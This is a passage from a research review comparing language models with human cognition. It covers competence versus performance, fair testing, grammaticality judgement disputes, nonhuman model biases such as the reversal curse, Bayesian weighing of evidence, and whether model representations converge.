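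Millière and Rathkopf adapt the distinction between competence and performance to models, which may not have knowledge in the human sense. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for success on a task under fair testing conditions, and performance as how close its behaviour comes to that standard. A competent system can perform badly, as when a nervous student fails an exam on a subject she knows well, and a system can perform well without competence, as when a student who doesn't know the subject passes by cheating.

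How much a failure counts as evidence depends on another ratio:

P(model fails | it has the ability) ÷ P(model fails | it lacks the ability)

A failure is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability when a model with the ability would be far less likely to fail than one without it. If the test is so awkward that a model would probably fail even with the ability, the failure is hardly evidence at all.

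### Species-fair comparison

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines should learn from those who compare adults with babies. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. So psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float. Babies stared at these longer than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating ones to fall.

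A fair comparison can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to speak, but this could be because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. In the 1970s researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

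A species-fair comparison gives people and machines equivalent instructions, practice and constraints. Firestone describes three ways to get closer to this. Researchers can give a machine human limits, for example by blurring its images the way the eye does. They can give people a machine's limits, such as a short list of permitted answers. Or they can give each a version of the task that suits it, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and children with stickers.

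Limiting people's answers helped to explain a famous mistake in image recognition. Some networks confidently classify certain patterns of stripes and noise as a crossword puzzle, which no person would do unprompted. But these networks can only choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people the same kind of pattern and made them choose too, from labels such as "crossword puzzle", "school bus" and "bagel". People agreed with the network more often than chance. They presumably didn't believe they were looking at a crossword, only that it was the best of the available answers, and the network's choice may mean no more than that. (Agreement above chance is still far from full agreement, so this explains only part of the difference.)

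Other differences remain after this kind of correction. In a 2018 study that Firestone cites, nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when they judged whether two simple shapes were the same. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the shapes were easy to see. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. It is hard to see how an unfair test could explain this difference.

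### Nested sentences

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models can keep track of one clause inside another. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the verb "holds" agrees with the singular "man", but the nouns on either side of "man", "keys" and "cabinets", are plural. The researchers gave four sizes of GPT-2 the sentence up to "holds" and compared the probabilities of "holds" and "hold" as the next word.

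The models almost always preferred the right verb when the words "near the cabinets" were left out, but with those words included they did worse than chance on sentences like this one, where the middle noun is singular and the other two are plural. People also find the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance in an earlier study by the same group, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models are worse than people at processing nested structure.

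However, the people and the models took different tests. The people had instructions, practice sentences and feedback, and they did the task in Italian. The models were given only an unfinished English sentence. Nothing in it showed that the aim was correct grammar, and predicting text accurately can include predicting the mistakes that writers make.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how Andrew Lampinen made the conditions more equal by giving Chinchilla, a larger model from 2022, several example sentences before each test sentence. Chinchilla then did better than people had, even on the hardest sentences. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human results and found that, even after training, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they encountered the difficult structures.

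Chinchilla probably improved because of the examples rather than its size, since GPT-3, which is larger, did no better than chance on the same type of sentence without examples. The examples may have taught Chinchilla something about nested sentences as well as showing it the task. That is a fair objection, but it applies to people too, since they also seem to have improved with practice. The evidence no longer supports the claim that people can handle these sentences and models can't, though it doesn't establish that both handle them in the same way.

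### Judging whether a sentence is grammatical

The second dispute began with Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct, and repeated every question ten times. Half the sentences were correct, but the models said "yes" 74.7 per cent of the time and were right only 57 per cent of the time. They also often changed their answers when asked the same question again. Eighty people did much better on the ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became more stable with repetition.

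(These early models leaned towards "yes", whereas several later chatbots lean towards "no" on moral questions. Neither lean seems to be a fixed feature of language models.)

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests more than grammar. Answering also requires understanding the term "grammatically correct" and reporting a judgement. They therefore paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant point of grammar, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and calculated the probability of each from the model's predictions. A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The models passed almost every time, except on sentences with one clause in the middle of another, where people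 had scored only 47.1 per cent. The probabilities also matched people's judgements of individual sentences fairly well. The more improbable a sentence was compared with its partner, the less people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two versions of GPT-3.

Hu and colleagues also noticed that people had pressed one of two keys, while the models had written free answers for the researchers to classify. When they gave four models the same instructions as people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but the older version of GPT-3. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 now scored higher than people. But both versions of GPT-3 still scored close to chance, so their answers did not reflect what their probabilities showed about grammar.

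People's scores depend partly on debatable marking. Dentella and colleagues counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, for example, but 43 per cent of people accepted sentences of that kind. The comparison of stability was also uneven. The models ran on default settings, which normally add some randomness to the choice of words, while a typical person answered all the questions in about nine minutes and could remember earlier answers to the same sentence. The researchers also excluded 14 people who failed simple attention checks, but did nothing equivalent for the models.

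*Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) argues that Hu's team overestimated the models by holding them to a different standard from people. The objection has merit, because nobody can read sentence probabilities from a person's mind, and choosing the better of two sentences is easier than judging one alone. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) found that even when models answer a question about grammar, they do better if they are given both sentences. Showing people the same pairs would make the comparison fairer.

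The two teams also measured different things. Dentella and colleagues tested whether models can give reliable judgments of grammaticality when asked, and the early ones could not. Hu and colleagues tested whether grammar affects the models' predictions, and found that it clearly does. Hu and colleagues' result removes one reason to think that models lack people's sensitivity to grammar, but early models still differed from people in how they used that sensitivity.

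### Why small models may look worse than they are

A test can be harder for some models than for others for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, studied this in 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. They tested four abilities, each in a more and a less demanding way. To test reasoning by analogy, for instance, they had models either write the next numbers in a pattern or choose them from a list. For tasks with right and wrong answers, they measured

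gap = log odds of success on the easier version − log odds of success on the harder version

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a small model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the easier version and 60 per cent on the harder one, its gap in log odds is log 4 − log 1.5, or about 0.98. A large model that succeeds 95 per cent of the time on the easier version and 92 per cent on the harder one has a gap of about 0.50.

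The gap tended to be smaller in larger models for all four abilities, and the trend was statistically clear for three. The Pythia family of models mostly did not follow this trend. The gap also shrank during the training of one model, OLMo 7B. Similarly, small children often fail a complicated version of a task after they can already do a simple one.

The exception among the abilities was answering trick questions. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, but many people answer $3. The larger models strongly preferred such intuitive wrong answers, so their mistakes on these questions were more humanlike than those of the smaller models.

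These results suggest caution about biases that are strongest in small or early models, such as the preference for certain letters. A small model may be able to answer the question but have trouble with the required format. That explanation doesn't fit self-preference on MMLU, where the Qwen models' excess vote for their own wrong answers grew with model size.

Hu and Frank admit that they define task demands informally. They treat a test as less demanding if it resembles the model's training or limits the possible answers. But they also cite a study by Peter West and colleagues in which models were better at producing answers than at choosing them, and they suspect that the wrong options in it were unusually tempting. If so, multiple choice can be the easier or the harder format, depending on how tempting the wrong options are.

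### What can hide an ability in a model

An auxiliary factor is a demand or limit in a test that is not part of the ability being tested but can hide it. Millière and Rathkopf use the term more broadly, to include obstacles inside the model, and describe three kinds of auxiliary factor.

*Task demands* are extra things a test requires, like stating a verdict about grammar. They are less obvious in letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", where the answer is MNQ. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could match people on such puzzles, but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Webb's team replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a program to help. People must also track positions, but they can do so easily with the scrambled alphabet in front of them.

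*Limits on computation* restrict how much work a model can do on the task itself, for example by making it answer without writing out any steps. Millière and Rathkopf show the effect with an experimental model that can repeat an internal calculation many times without writing anything. In the test sentence, someone puts glow sticks in jars but has to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

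*Interference* occurs when a model has a mechanism that would solve the problem, but another mechanism disrupts it. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that learn a kind of clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 can equal 2. Partway through training, a network had already learned a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier still lowered its accuracy on new problems. Later training removed the memorised answers.

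Millière and Rathkopf's charge of mechanistic chauvinism is about successes rather than failures. They argue that an unfamiliar method still counts as competence if it is general. They accept that a giant table of memorised sums would not amount to competence at addition, because it could not handle a new sum.

This is a good reason not to dismiss a model's abilities, but it doesn't support the case for shared cognition. It isn't chauvinistic to say that a model adds differently from people if their methods do differ. A fair test can show that a model and a person both have an ability without showing whether they have it for the same reason.

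### Objections to making excuses for models

These ideas could be used to excuse any failure. If a model fails without examples, a defender can say it needed them, and if it fails with examples, the defender can say it may have needed more time. Interference is an especially easy excuse, because anyone can suppose that a working mechanism exists somewhere in the network.

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for models. As Hu and Levy explain his argument, people can correct a slip if they have more time, but a model's weights and the preceding text completely determine its probabilities, so extra time doesn't help it. Its failures are therefore failures of competence. This may be right about a single prediction, but it is less convincing about a model that writes out its reasoning, since each new step changes the text from which the model predicts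 the next one. Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance.

A related objection is that an ability is fragile if other processes easily disrupt it. Millière and Rathkopf reply that if researchers can isolate the working mechanism, the model has the ability even when something else suppresses it. This reply is reasonable for clock arithmetic, where researchers have found the mechanism, but harder to apply to a large model whose answer changes with a colon, because nobody has isolated the relevant mechanism there.

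Even if the reply succeeds, a model's fragility can be a real difference from people. A mathematician who forgot how to add whenever a question was in capital letters would have an unusual mind, even if their underlying method was good. Memory limits and distractions are also part of human cognition, although Chomsky set them aside to study grammar. Two systems might therefore share a competence but differ in the processes that turn it into behaviour.

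Researchers who give a model the benefit of the doubt when it fails must also check whether its successes come from the ability being tested. Millière describes a study in which GPT-2 usually matched words like "himself" to the right noun, apparently by using a shortcut. In "The boy promised his sisters to behave himself", "himself" refers to the boy, although "sisters" is nearer. GPT-2 performed at chance on sentences with this structure because it tended to choose the nearest noun. Without such sentences in the test, the shortcut would have looked like knowledge of grammar.

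Researchers can check for some shortcuts by making familiar word associations useless. In a 2018 study, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues replaced the main words in sentences with random ones, leaving them grammatical but meaningless. Older networks became only slightly less accurate at choosing the right verb form, so they were not relying mainly on which words usually occur together.

A model's high score on a human test raises the same problem. *Position* (2025) points out that exams, intelligence tests and personality questionnaires depend on assumptions that researchers have checked only on people. A person who can answer hard exam questions can usually do many related things, but a model with the same score may not be able to do them.

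### How to test an excuse

An excuse for a model's failure is testable if it predicts something besides that failure. If counting is the obstacle in the scrambled-alphabet puzzles, then models should count badly without help, and those that count worst should do worst on the puzzles. A counting tool should close most of the gap between models and people, while an equally helpful tool for something else should not. If models still fail with the counting tool, counting was not the main problem.

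A fair comparison should remove obstacles that hide a model's ability without supplying the ability itself. Examples in a prompt can explain a task, but they can also teach the model how to do it. A useful control would be a model trained only on sentences with their words in random order, which should know little about nested clauses. If the same examples brought it up to Chinchilla's level, they would be teaching the grammar. If it stayed near chance, the examples were probably helping Chinchilla use what it already knew.

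Researchers can also impose the obstacle on people, as Zhou and Firestone did with the list of labels. If models prefer certain letters because they have to answer in one step, people might develop a similar preference when they have to press a letter almost immediately. If people then made more mistakes but favoured no letter, the pressure alone would not explain the bias in models. Explaining it would require some further difference between models and people, which the excuse was supposed to make unnecessary.

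Looking inside a model can show whether it lacks a mechanism or has one that is suppressed. Datta and colleagues' work on letter counting is a promising case, because a few late components seemed to suppress the right count. But Millière warns that a classifier can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. The stronger test is to switch off the components that seem to interfere. If the model then counts correctly, it had a working way to count. If it still fails, the information was present but the model could not use it, which is closer to lacking the ability than to having it suppressed.

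## What non-human biases do to the case from humanlike ones

Some, but not all, differences between models and people disappear in a fairer test. Anyone who cites shared biases as evidence of shared cognition has to weigh them against the model biases that people don't share. How much a non-human bias counts against that argument depends mostly on where in the model it arises.

### The six cases side by side

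| Bias | Where it mostly arises | In larger or newer models | With written reasoning | In people and other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing by letter or place | Output: turning a choice into a letter | Smaller, but unevenly | Usually much smaller | People favour certain places; letters untested |
| Changing with the formatting | Input, and partly the scoring | Average scores steadier, single answers less so | Little evidence | People react to wording; thin evidence on mere appearance |
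| Doing worse on unlikely strings | Producing the answer | Still present in 2026 | Smaller, but not gone | People misread unlikely words; untested with pen and paper |
| Reversal curse | Storing or looking up facts | No smaller in larger versions of GPT-3 | Little evidence, but models can reverse a fact in the prompt | People and baboons form backward links; pigeons and macaques did not |
| Self-preference | Evaluation | Grew with size on one test | Mixed results | People overrate their own work and voices |
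| Answering "no" to moral questions | Output: reducing a view to one word | Varies by model | Weaker where it was largest | People usually lean towards "yes" |

The letter bias and the lean towards "no" are the most alike, since both seem to arise largely in the output and matter most when the model is nearly undecided. The reversal curse is different because the missing step lies between the question and the answer. Self-preference is the only one of the six that grew steadily with model size in any of the experiments.

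Written reasoning is a less dependable remedy than the table suggests. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured position bias in four small models on choices that reveal attitudes to risk, using an estimate that is zero when there is no bias. When the models explained their reasoning before choosing, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B and went from 0.31 to −1.14 in Qwen 3 8B, where the bias reversed direction and grew. One likely explanation is that such choices have no right answer, so reasoning may never make the model confident in an option.

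### Studies of many biases at once

Researchers can easily pick single cases selectively, because anyone who looks for humanlike errors will usually find some. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 16 classic psychology questions, 100 times each. They classified each answer as rational, humanlike (the mistake most people make) or neither.

In one question, you have received $1,000 and must choose between a certain $500 more and a coin toss for another $1,000. In the second version, you have received $2,000 and must choose between a certain loss of $500 and a coin toss that could lose you $1,000. Both versions offer the same possible final amounts, but most people take the certain $500 in the first and the coin toss in the second. Bini and colleagues counted choosing the certain option in both versions as rational.

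The four strongest models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, rarely gave answers that were neither rational nor humanlike. GPT-4 did so on only one of the 16 questions. This is impressive because a model that answered at random would give such answers half the time on the question above. However, that question cannot detect a preference for a particular letter, because the certain option was B in both versions and a model that always chose B would count as rational.

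The models also answered questions about beliefs differently from questions about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, and mostly humanlike on five of the six about preferences. Newer models were generally more rational about beliefs and more humanlike about preferences than older ones. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings passes on human preferences, while more data and computing power help a model find the right answer where there is one.

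An earlier study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found nearly the opposite. According to The Decoder's *Inconsistent and illogical*, most of the wrong answers from seven models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, were not humanlike. Many involved bad arithmetic or broke the rules of probability, and the same model often gave quite different answers to the same problem. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) attributes such disagreements partly to differences between the models and between the tasks. It adds that the latest commercial models no longer make the familiar errors on the classic tests.

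In ten experiments with 66,000 conversations, Stamatogiannakis and colleagues found that models exaggerated, weakened or reversed human biases. Answers to the same or similar prompts also changed after a delay and differed between models and between independent studies. Some accounts emphasise the similarity to people instead, such as *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), which describes models as reproducing the whole catalogue of human biases, often in exaggerated form.

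*A Warning for AI Biases at Work* (2024) reports 40,000 similar trials with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test was the Linda problem, in which people hear about a politically active woman and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. GPT-4's answers were biased in 98.7 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5's in 8.5 per cent. On anchoring, GPT-4's answers shifted in the opposite direction from people's.

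In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, all seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, showed the reversals on four of the six biases. With only five test items per bias, the reversals were statistically reliable for just one bias, the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss.

A reversed bias, in which a model errs in the opposite direction from people, is hard for both sides of the debate to explain. *A Warning for AI Biases at Work* argues that it probably doesn't come from the training data, because a model that copied people would also copy the direction of their mistakes. But a model that thought as people do would err in that direction too. Later training may have taught these models to avoid well-known mistakes and made them overcorrect, though that is a guess.

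### Whether different remedies mean different causes

Six odd biases count as six pieces of evidence only if they have separate causes. If they all came from one weakness in how models produce short answers, they would count as little more than one piece.

If a remedy works on some biases but not others, those biases may have separate causes. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The models chose the first option on opinion questions 77 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent expected by chance. Instructions against bias improved a measure of independence from position by 40.5 per cent, but lowered accuracy on tests of judgement biases such as anchoring by 4.4 per cent.

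The team also changed the internal activity of the two open models directly. They compared a model's activity on prompts that encouraged a bias with its activity on prompts that discouraged it, and called the average difference v. Then they subtracted a multiple of v while the model answered:

new activity = old activity − α × v

This reduced bias by 26 to 32 per cent. Reducing judgement biases took a larger α than reducing position preferences, and in Qwen the change also had to be made in an earlier layer. Huang and colleagues conclude that the biases fall into two groups, deep habits of judgement and shallower habits from later training.

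Their own checks weaken this conclusion. When v was calculated from one kind of bias, it reduced other kinds almost as well, and even random directions came close. So the method may just disturb the model enough to change its usual answer, rather than remove a particular cause of bias.

Psychologists know this problem from patients with brain damage. If one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A, the pattern is called a double dissociation. Many researchers have taken it as a sign of two separate systems. Chater objects in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that some people are allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and others to peanuts but not prawns, yet this doesn't show that people have a separate digestive system for each food. Two abilities can rely on nearly all the same components and differ in one small one.

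Chater also points out that two tasks may use the same parts while only one has a back-up. Someone who hurts their right hand can still pick fruit with the left, but can't write on a blackboard with it. Written reasoning may be a back-up of this kind, giving a model a second way to get from its answer to the matching letter, but not from a description to a stored name. The letter bias could therefore shrink while the reversal curse persists, even if both had the same cause.

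Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stricter test. It looks for a reversed association, in which performance on two tasks rises together under some conditions and moves in opposite directions under others. A single process can't produce this pattern if it affects each task steadily in one direction. Kadlec and van Rooij agree that the pattern is enough to infer at least two processes. The results of Huang and colleagues look a little like this, since the changes to internal activity reduced both kinds of bias while instructions reduced one and worsened the other. But the team tuned the internal changes separately for each kind of bias and scored them differently from the instructions, so the comparison doesn't really pass the test.

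Changing the training is a more direct way to find causes. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They measured 32 known human biases in the resulting models. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data.

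Pretraining seems to determine which biases later training will bring out, but the biases may not be visible before that training. On three biases that Itzhak and colleagues examined closely, neither pretrained model scored above 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, and after instruction training some scores passed 0.3 in one direction or the other. The lean towards "no" may have a different origin, since only the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed it, but Itzhak and colleagues did not test it. This is some evidence that the biases have more than one cause, but not enough to treat the six as independent.

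### The inference in numbers

A calculation shows how biases of different kinds add up. Suppose there are only two explanations for a model's humanlike behaviour, shared cognition and the imitation of text. Each new bias changes the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × P(bias | shared cognition) ÷ P(bias | text imitation)

All the probabilities in the next table are invented. They start from even odds.

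| Evidence | If cognition is shared | If the model imitates text | New odds | Probability of shared cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A humanlike bias | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| Then a non-human bias in central processing | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.44 to 1 | 31% |
| Or instead, a non-human bias in handling the input | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.19 to 1 | 54% |

The humanlike bias is only slight evidence for shared cognition. The non-human bias in central processing is stronger evidence against it, because a system that worked as people do would have only a 30 per cent chance of showing that bias.

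The last row covers a bias that comes from how the model takes in text. Even a model that thought exactly as people do after reading the question would probably have trouble with some inputs that people read easily. The two probabilities are close together, so the bias hardly changes the odds. Equally strange behaviours can therefore differ in how much they count as evidence, depending on where they come from.

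Of the six biases, those that arise mostly in the input or output are closer to the last row. The reversal curse is the closest to the third row, at least for a model that answers from its weights alone, because storing and recalling facts is a central part of cognition.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the biases are independent, so it matters whether they have separate causes. Three independent biases like the one in the third row, together with the humanlike one, would lower the probability of shared cognition to about 5 per cent. If all three had the same cause, the second and third would add almost no evidence, and the probability would stay near 31 per cent. The same caution applies to a long list of humanlike biases that a model learned from the same books.

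The figure of 0.6 for imitation may also be too low for some humanlike biases. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment on three open models. In the original, several people in a row give the same plainly wrong answer about the length of a line, and real participants go along with them about a third of the time. When the prompt presented this as a routine group task, gpt-oss-120B never went along. When it said that the task was a replication of Asch's experiment, the model went along 83.3 per cent of the time, sometimes after writing down the right answer. (The two Llama models almost never went along in either case.)

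The whole pattern is what one would expect from a model that has read about the experiment and acts out the famous result, though the 83 per cent alone would look like a strong humanlike bias. Bose allows that the model may instead have taken the experiment's name as a hint about what to do, which wouldn't support shared cognition either. Conformity that depends on the experimenter naming the experiment is probably more likely under imitation than under shared cognition, so this humanlike result should lower the odds of shared cognition.

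Researchers could replace some of the invented numbers with measurements. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used a task about what somebody wrongly believes to test 41 open models for an effect that an earlier study had found in people. The spread of results across models gives an estimate of how likely the effect is in a system that has learned only from text. The results can't supply the other half of the ratio, and the estimate assumes that the models learned from text without humanlike processes, which is the point in dispute.

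### Whether one deep difference is enough

Some people would argue that a model doesn't work as people do, because if it did, it would behave as they do, and it plainly doesn't. This argument is logically valid, but Guest and Martin (2023) complain in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers seldom use it. When a network's behaviour or activity matches that of people, researchers take the match as a sign that the network works like a brain. But when changes to a picture too small for people to see make the network mistake a panda for a gibbon, researchers conclude only that it needs better training or a better design.

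A researcher who counts the biases that models share with people should also count the ones they don't share. But how strongly a mismatch counts against a claim of shared cognition depends on how much the claim covers. One good counterexample would refute the claim that models have the whole of human cognition. The narrower claim that models and people draw on similar associations when they judge an argument could survive the reversal curse, because it doesn't cover how either of them stores facts.

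Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that various human biases depend on age, language, culture and clinical condition. If a missing bias were enough to show a different kind of mind, many people would not share cognition with their neighbours.

Brain damage can cause much larger differences. Chater mentions phonological dyslexia, in which people can still read most familiar words aloud but have great trouble with made-up ones. This would look as odd in an ordinary reader as GPT-4's trouble with decoding nonsense words. Yet these patients understand speech, plan their day and recognise their friends much as other people do. So a deep difference in reading, though good evidence about how someone reads, is weak evidence about the rest of their cognition.

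(Chater also notes that a single case like this can rule out whole classes of theory, if no theory in the class can produce it. So a deep difference can be decisive against a specific account of how models and people do something.)

### Whether any difference can be excused

The opposite position is that non-human biases are to be expected, because any two systems will differ in their details even if they carry out the same process. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, describe a similar disagreement in brain science, where some researchers praise neural networks as the best current models of how the brain processes information and others criticise them for their failures.

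People and language models can share a process and still differ in details that the process leaves open. Two cooks can follow the same recipe in a gas oven and an electric one, and their cakes will brown differently at the edges. But if only one of the cakes contains eggs, the cooks were not following the same recipe.

This gives a rough way to sort the six biases. If the shared process is to weigh the options, settle on one and then report it, how the report happens is left open, so a bias towards certain letters is like the browning. If the claim is instead that models and people both store facts as information about things, that process could not easily leave open whether someone can name the composer of a piece from its title, so the reversal curse is more like the missing eggs.

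Someone who believes in shared cognition should do this sorting before the experiments, and not after a failure.

### From behaviour to mechanism

Guest and Martin have a more basic objection to the case from humanlike biases. A model that works as people do will behave like them, but it doesn't follow that a model that behaves like people works as they do. They illustrate this with two clocks that look the same and show the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. A person can learn the time from either clock, but can't learn how one works by looking at the other.

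This is logically correct, and it means that a shared bias can't prove shared cognition. But behaviour may still be evidence. Guest and Martin themselves accept that observations can support or undermine a proposed mechanism, as long as someone has specified it first.

We can learn more about how a clock works from its faults than from seeing it show the right time. If two clocks both stop when tilted, both probably have a pendulum, because tilting doesn't stop a microchip. Similarly, an error that models and people share is better evidence of a shared mechanism if it grows and shrinks under the same conditions in both.

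Models do less well on this stricter comparison. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects in dozens of psychological experiments, but only 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions, where the size of one effect depends on another condition. Interactions are often harder to detect in people too, so the gap may not be entirely due to different mechanisms. Newer models are not always closer to people. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, GPT-4.1 matched human biases best, and the GPT-5 family often got the pattern wrong.

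*The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested another such prediction. A popular theory holds that human biases come from fast, intuitive thinking and that slow deliberation can override them. If reasoning models worked this way, their biases should shrink as they reason for longer. None of the four reasoning models showed a reliable decline. By contrast, an instruction to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring on all five anchoring items, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The test is limited because GPT-5.1 never averaged more than about 225 tokens of reasoning on any item, and the theory may be wrong about people as well.

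Research on animals relies on the same inference from behaviour to mechanism. Guest and Martin find the same logical mistake, for example, in the argument that monkeys and people divide objects into the same important categories, because activity in a visual area of their brains is similar. Most people would still find the argument more convincing for monkeys than for language models, and the calculation above shows why. Monkeys and people inherited much of their brains from common ancestors, so a shared mechanism is likely even before any test.

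The macaques that learned links in only one direction showed a failure that resembles the reversal curse. With invented numbers again, suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that macaques and people share most of their cognition, and that this failure is three times as likely if they don't. The failure lowers that probability from 90 to 75 per cent. For a language model that starts at even odds, equally strong evidence lowers it from 50 to 25 per cent.

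Two people could agree about every experiment on models and still disagree about shared cognition if they started with different odds for it. Models have no common ancestry with people that would raise those odds. They learn from human writing, but that makes humanlike behaviour more likely whether or not the processes behind it are shared.

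## Similar internal representations alongside different errors

Behaviour is only indirect evidence of the processes behind it, so some researchers compare models' internal representations with those of other models and human brains. They often find representational convergence, meaning that separately trained systems arrange the same things in similar ways. This is probably the best evidence for shared cognition, and it comes from the same kinds of model that favour certain letters and can't reverse a stored fact.

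### Comparing two systems by their nearest neighbours

When a model processes a sentence or picture, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its representation of the input. Researchers can't compare two models' lists directly, because the lists may differ in length and the third number in one doesn't correspond to the third in the other. But they can check whether inputs that have similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other.

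A common method uses nearest neighbours. For each item, the researchers find the k other items with the closest representations in each model, and calculate

overlap = number of neighbours that both models share ÷ k

They then average the overlap over all the items. In this invented example, a language model reads descriptions of six animals, an image model processes photographs of them, and k is 1:

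| Animal | Nearest in the language model | Nearest in the image model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Whale | Shark | 0 |
| Whale | Dolphin | Dolphin | 1 |
| Shark | Whale | Dolphin | 0 |
| Robin | Sparrow | Sparrow | 1 |
| Sparrow | Robin | Robin | 1 |
| Owl | Robin | Sparrow | 0 |

The average is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for neighbours picked at random. If k is 2, and in both models each sea animal is closest to the other two sea animals and each bird to the other two birds, the average rises to 1. This is because the two groups are the same in both models, even though the order of neighbours within them differs.

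Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items at once. One correlates the distances between all pairs of items in one model with the distances between the same pairs in the other. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1 and mostly reflects the main directions in which the representations vary.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a single model of reality, whether the networks learn from text, pictures or sound. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis because captions and photographs are partial views of one world, much as Plato thought the things we see are shadows of ideal forms. Human brains have to represent that world too, so the hypothesis would strengthen the case for shared cognition if it is right.

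*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of the reasons for expecting convergence. Each task a network must perform rules out some representations, so fewer are possible for a network with many tasks. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency grows with size.

The main evidence came from 1,024 pictures on Wikipedia and their captions. Huh's team compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and found more overlap for stronger language models. The overlap was modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the same pictures and captions, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama shared 13.5 per cent of their neighbours, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance.

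### Why larger models can look more alike than they are

Some of the apparent convergence comes from the similarity measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two ways in which larger models get higher similarity scores without being more similar.

One concerns width, the number of numbers in each representation. When representations are wide and the researchers have few items to compare, even unrelated representations line up to some extent by accident. For CKA, the score that two unrelated models would get grows roughly in proportion to

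d ÷ n

where d is the width and n is the number of items. The other concerns depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 chances of a lucky match, while two with 80 layers offer 6,400.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the items, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and recalculating the score many times. A real score counts only if it is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. If the researchers report the best pair of layers, they also take the best pair from every shuffle.

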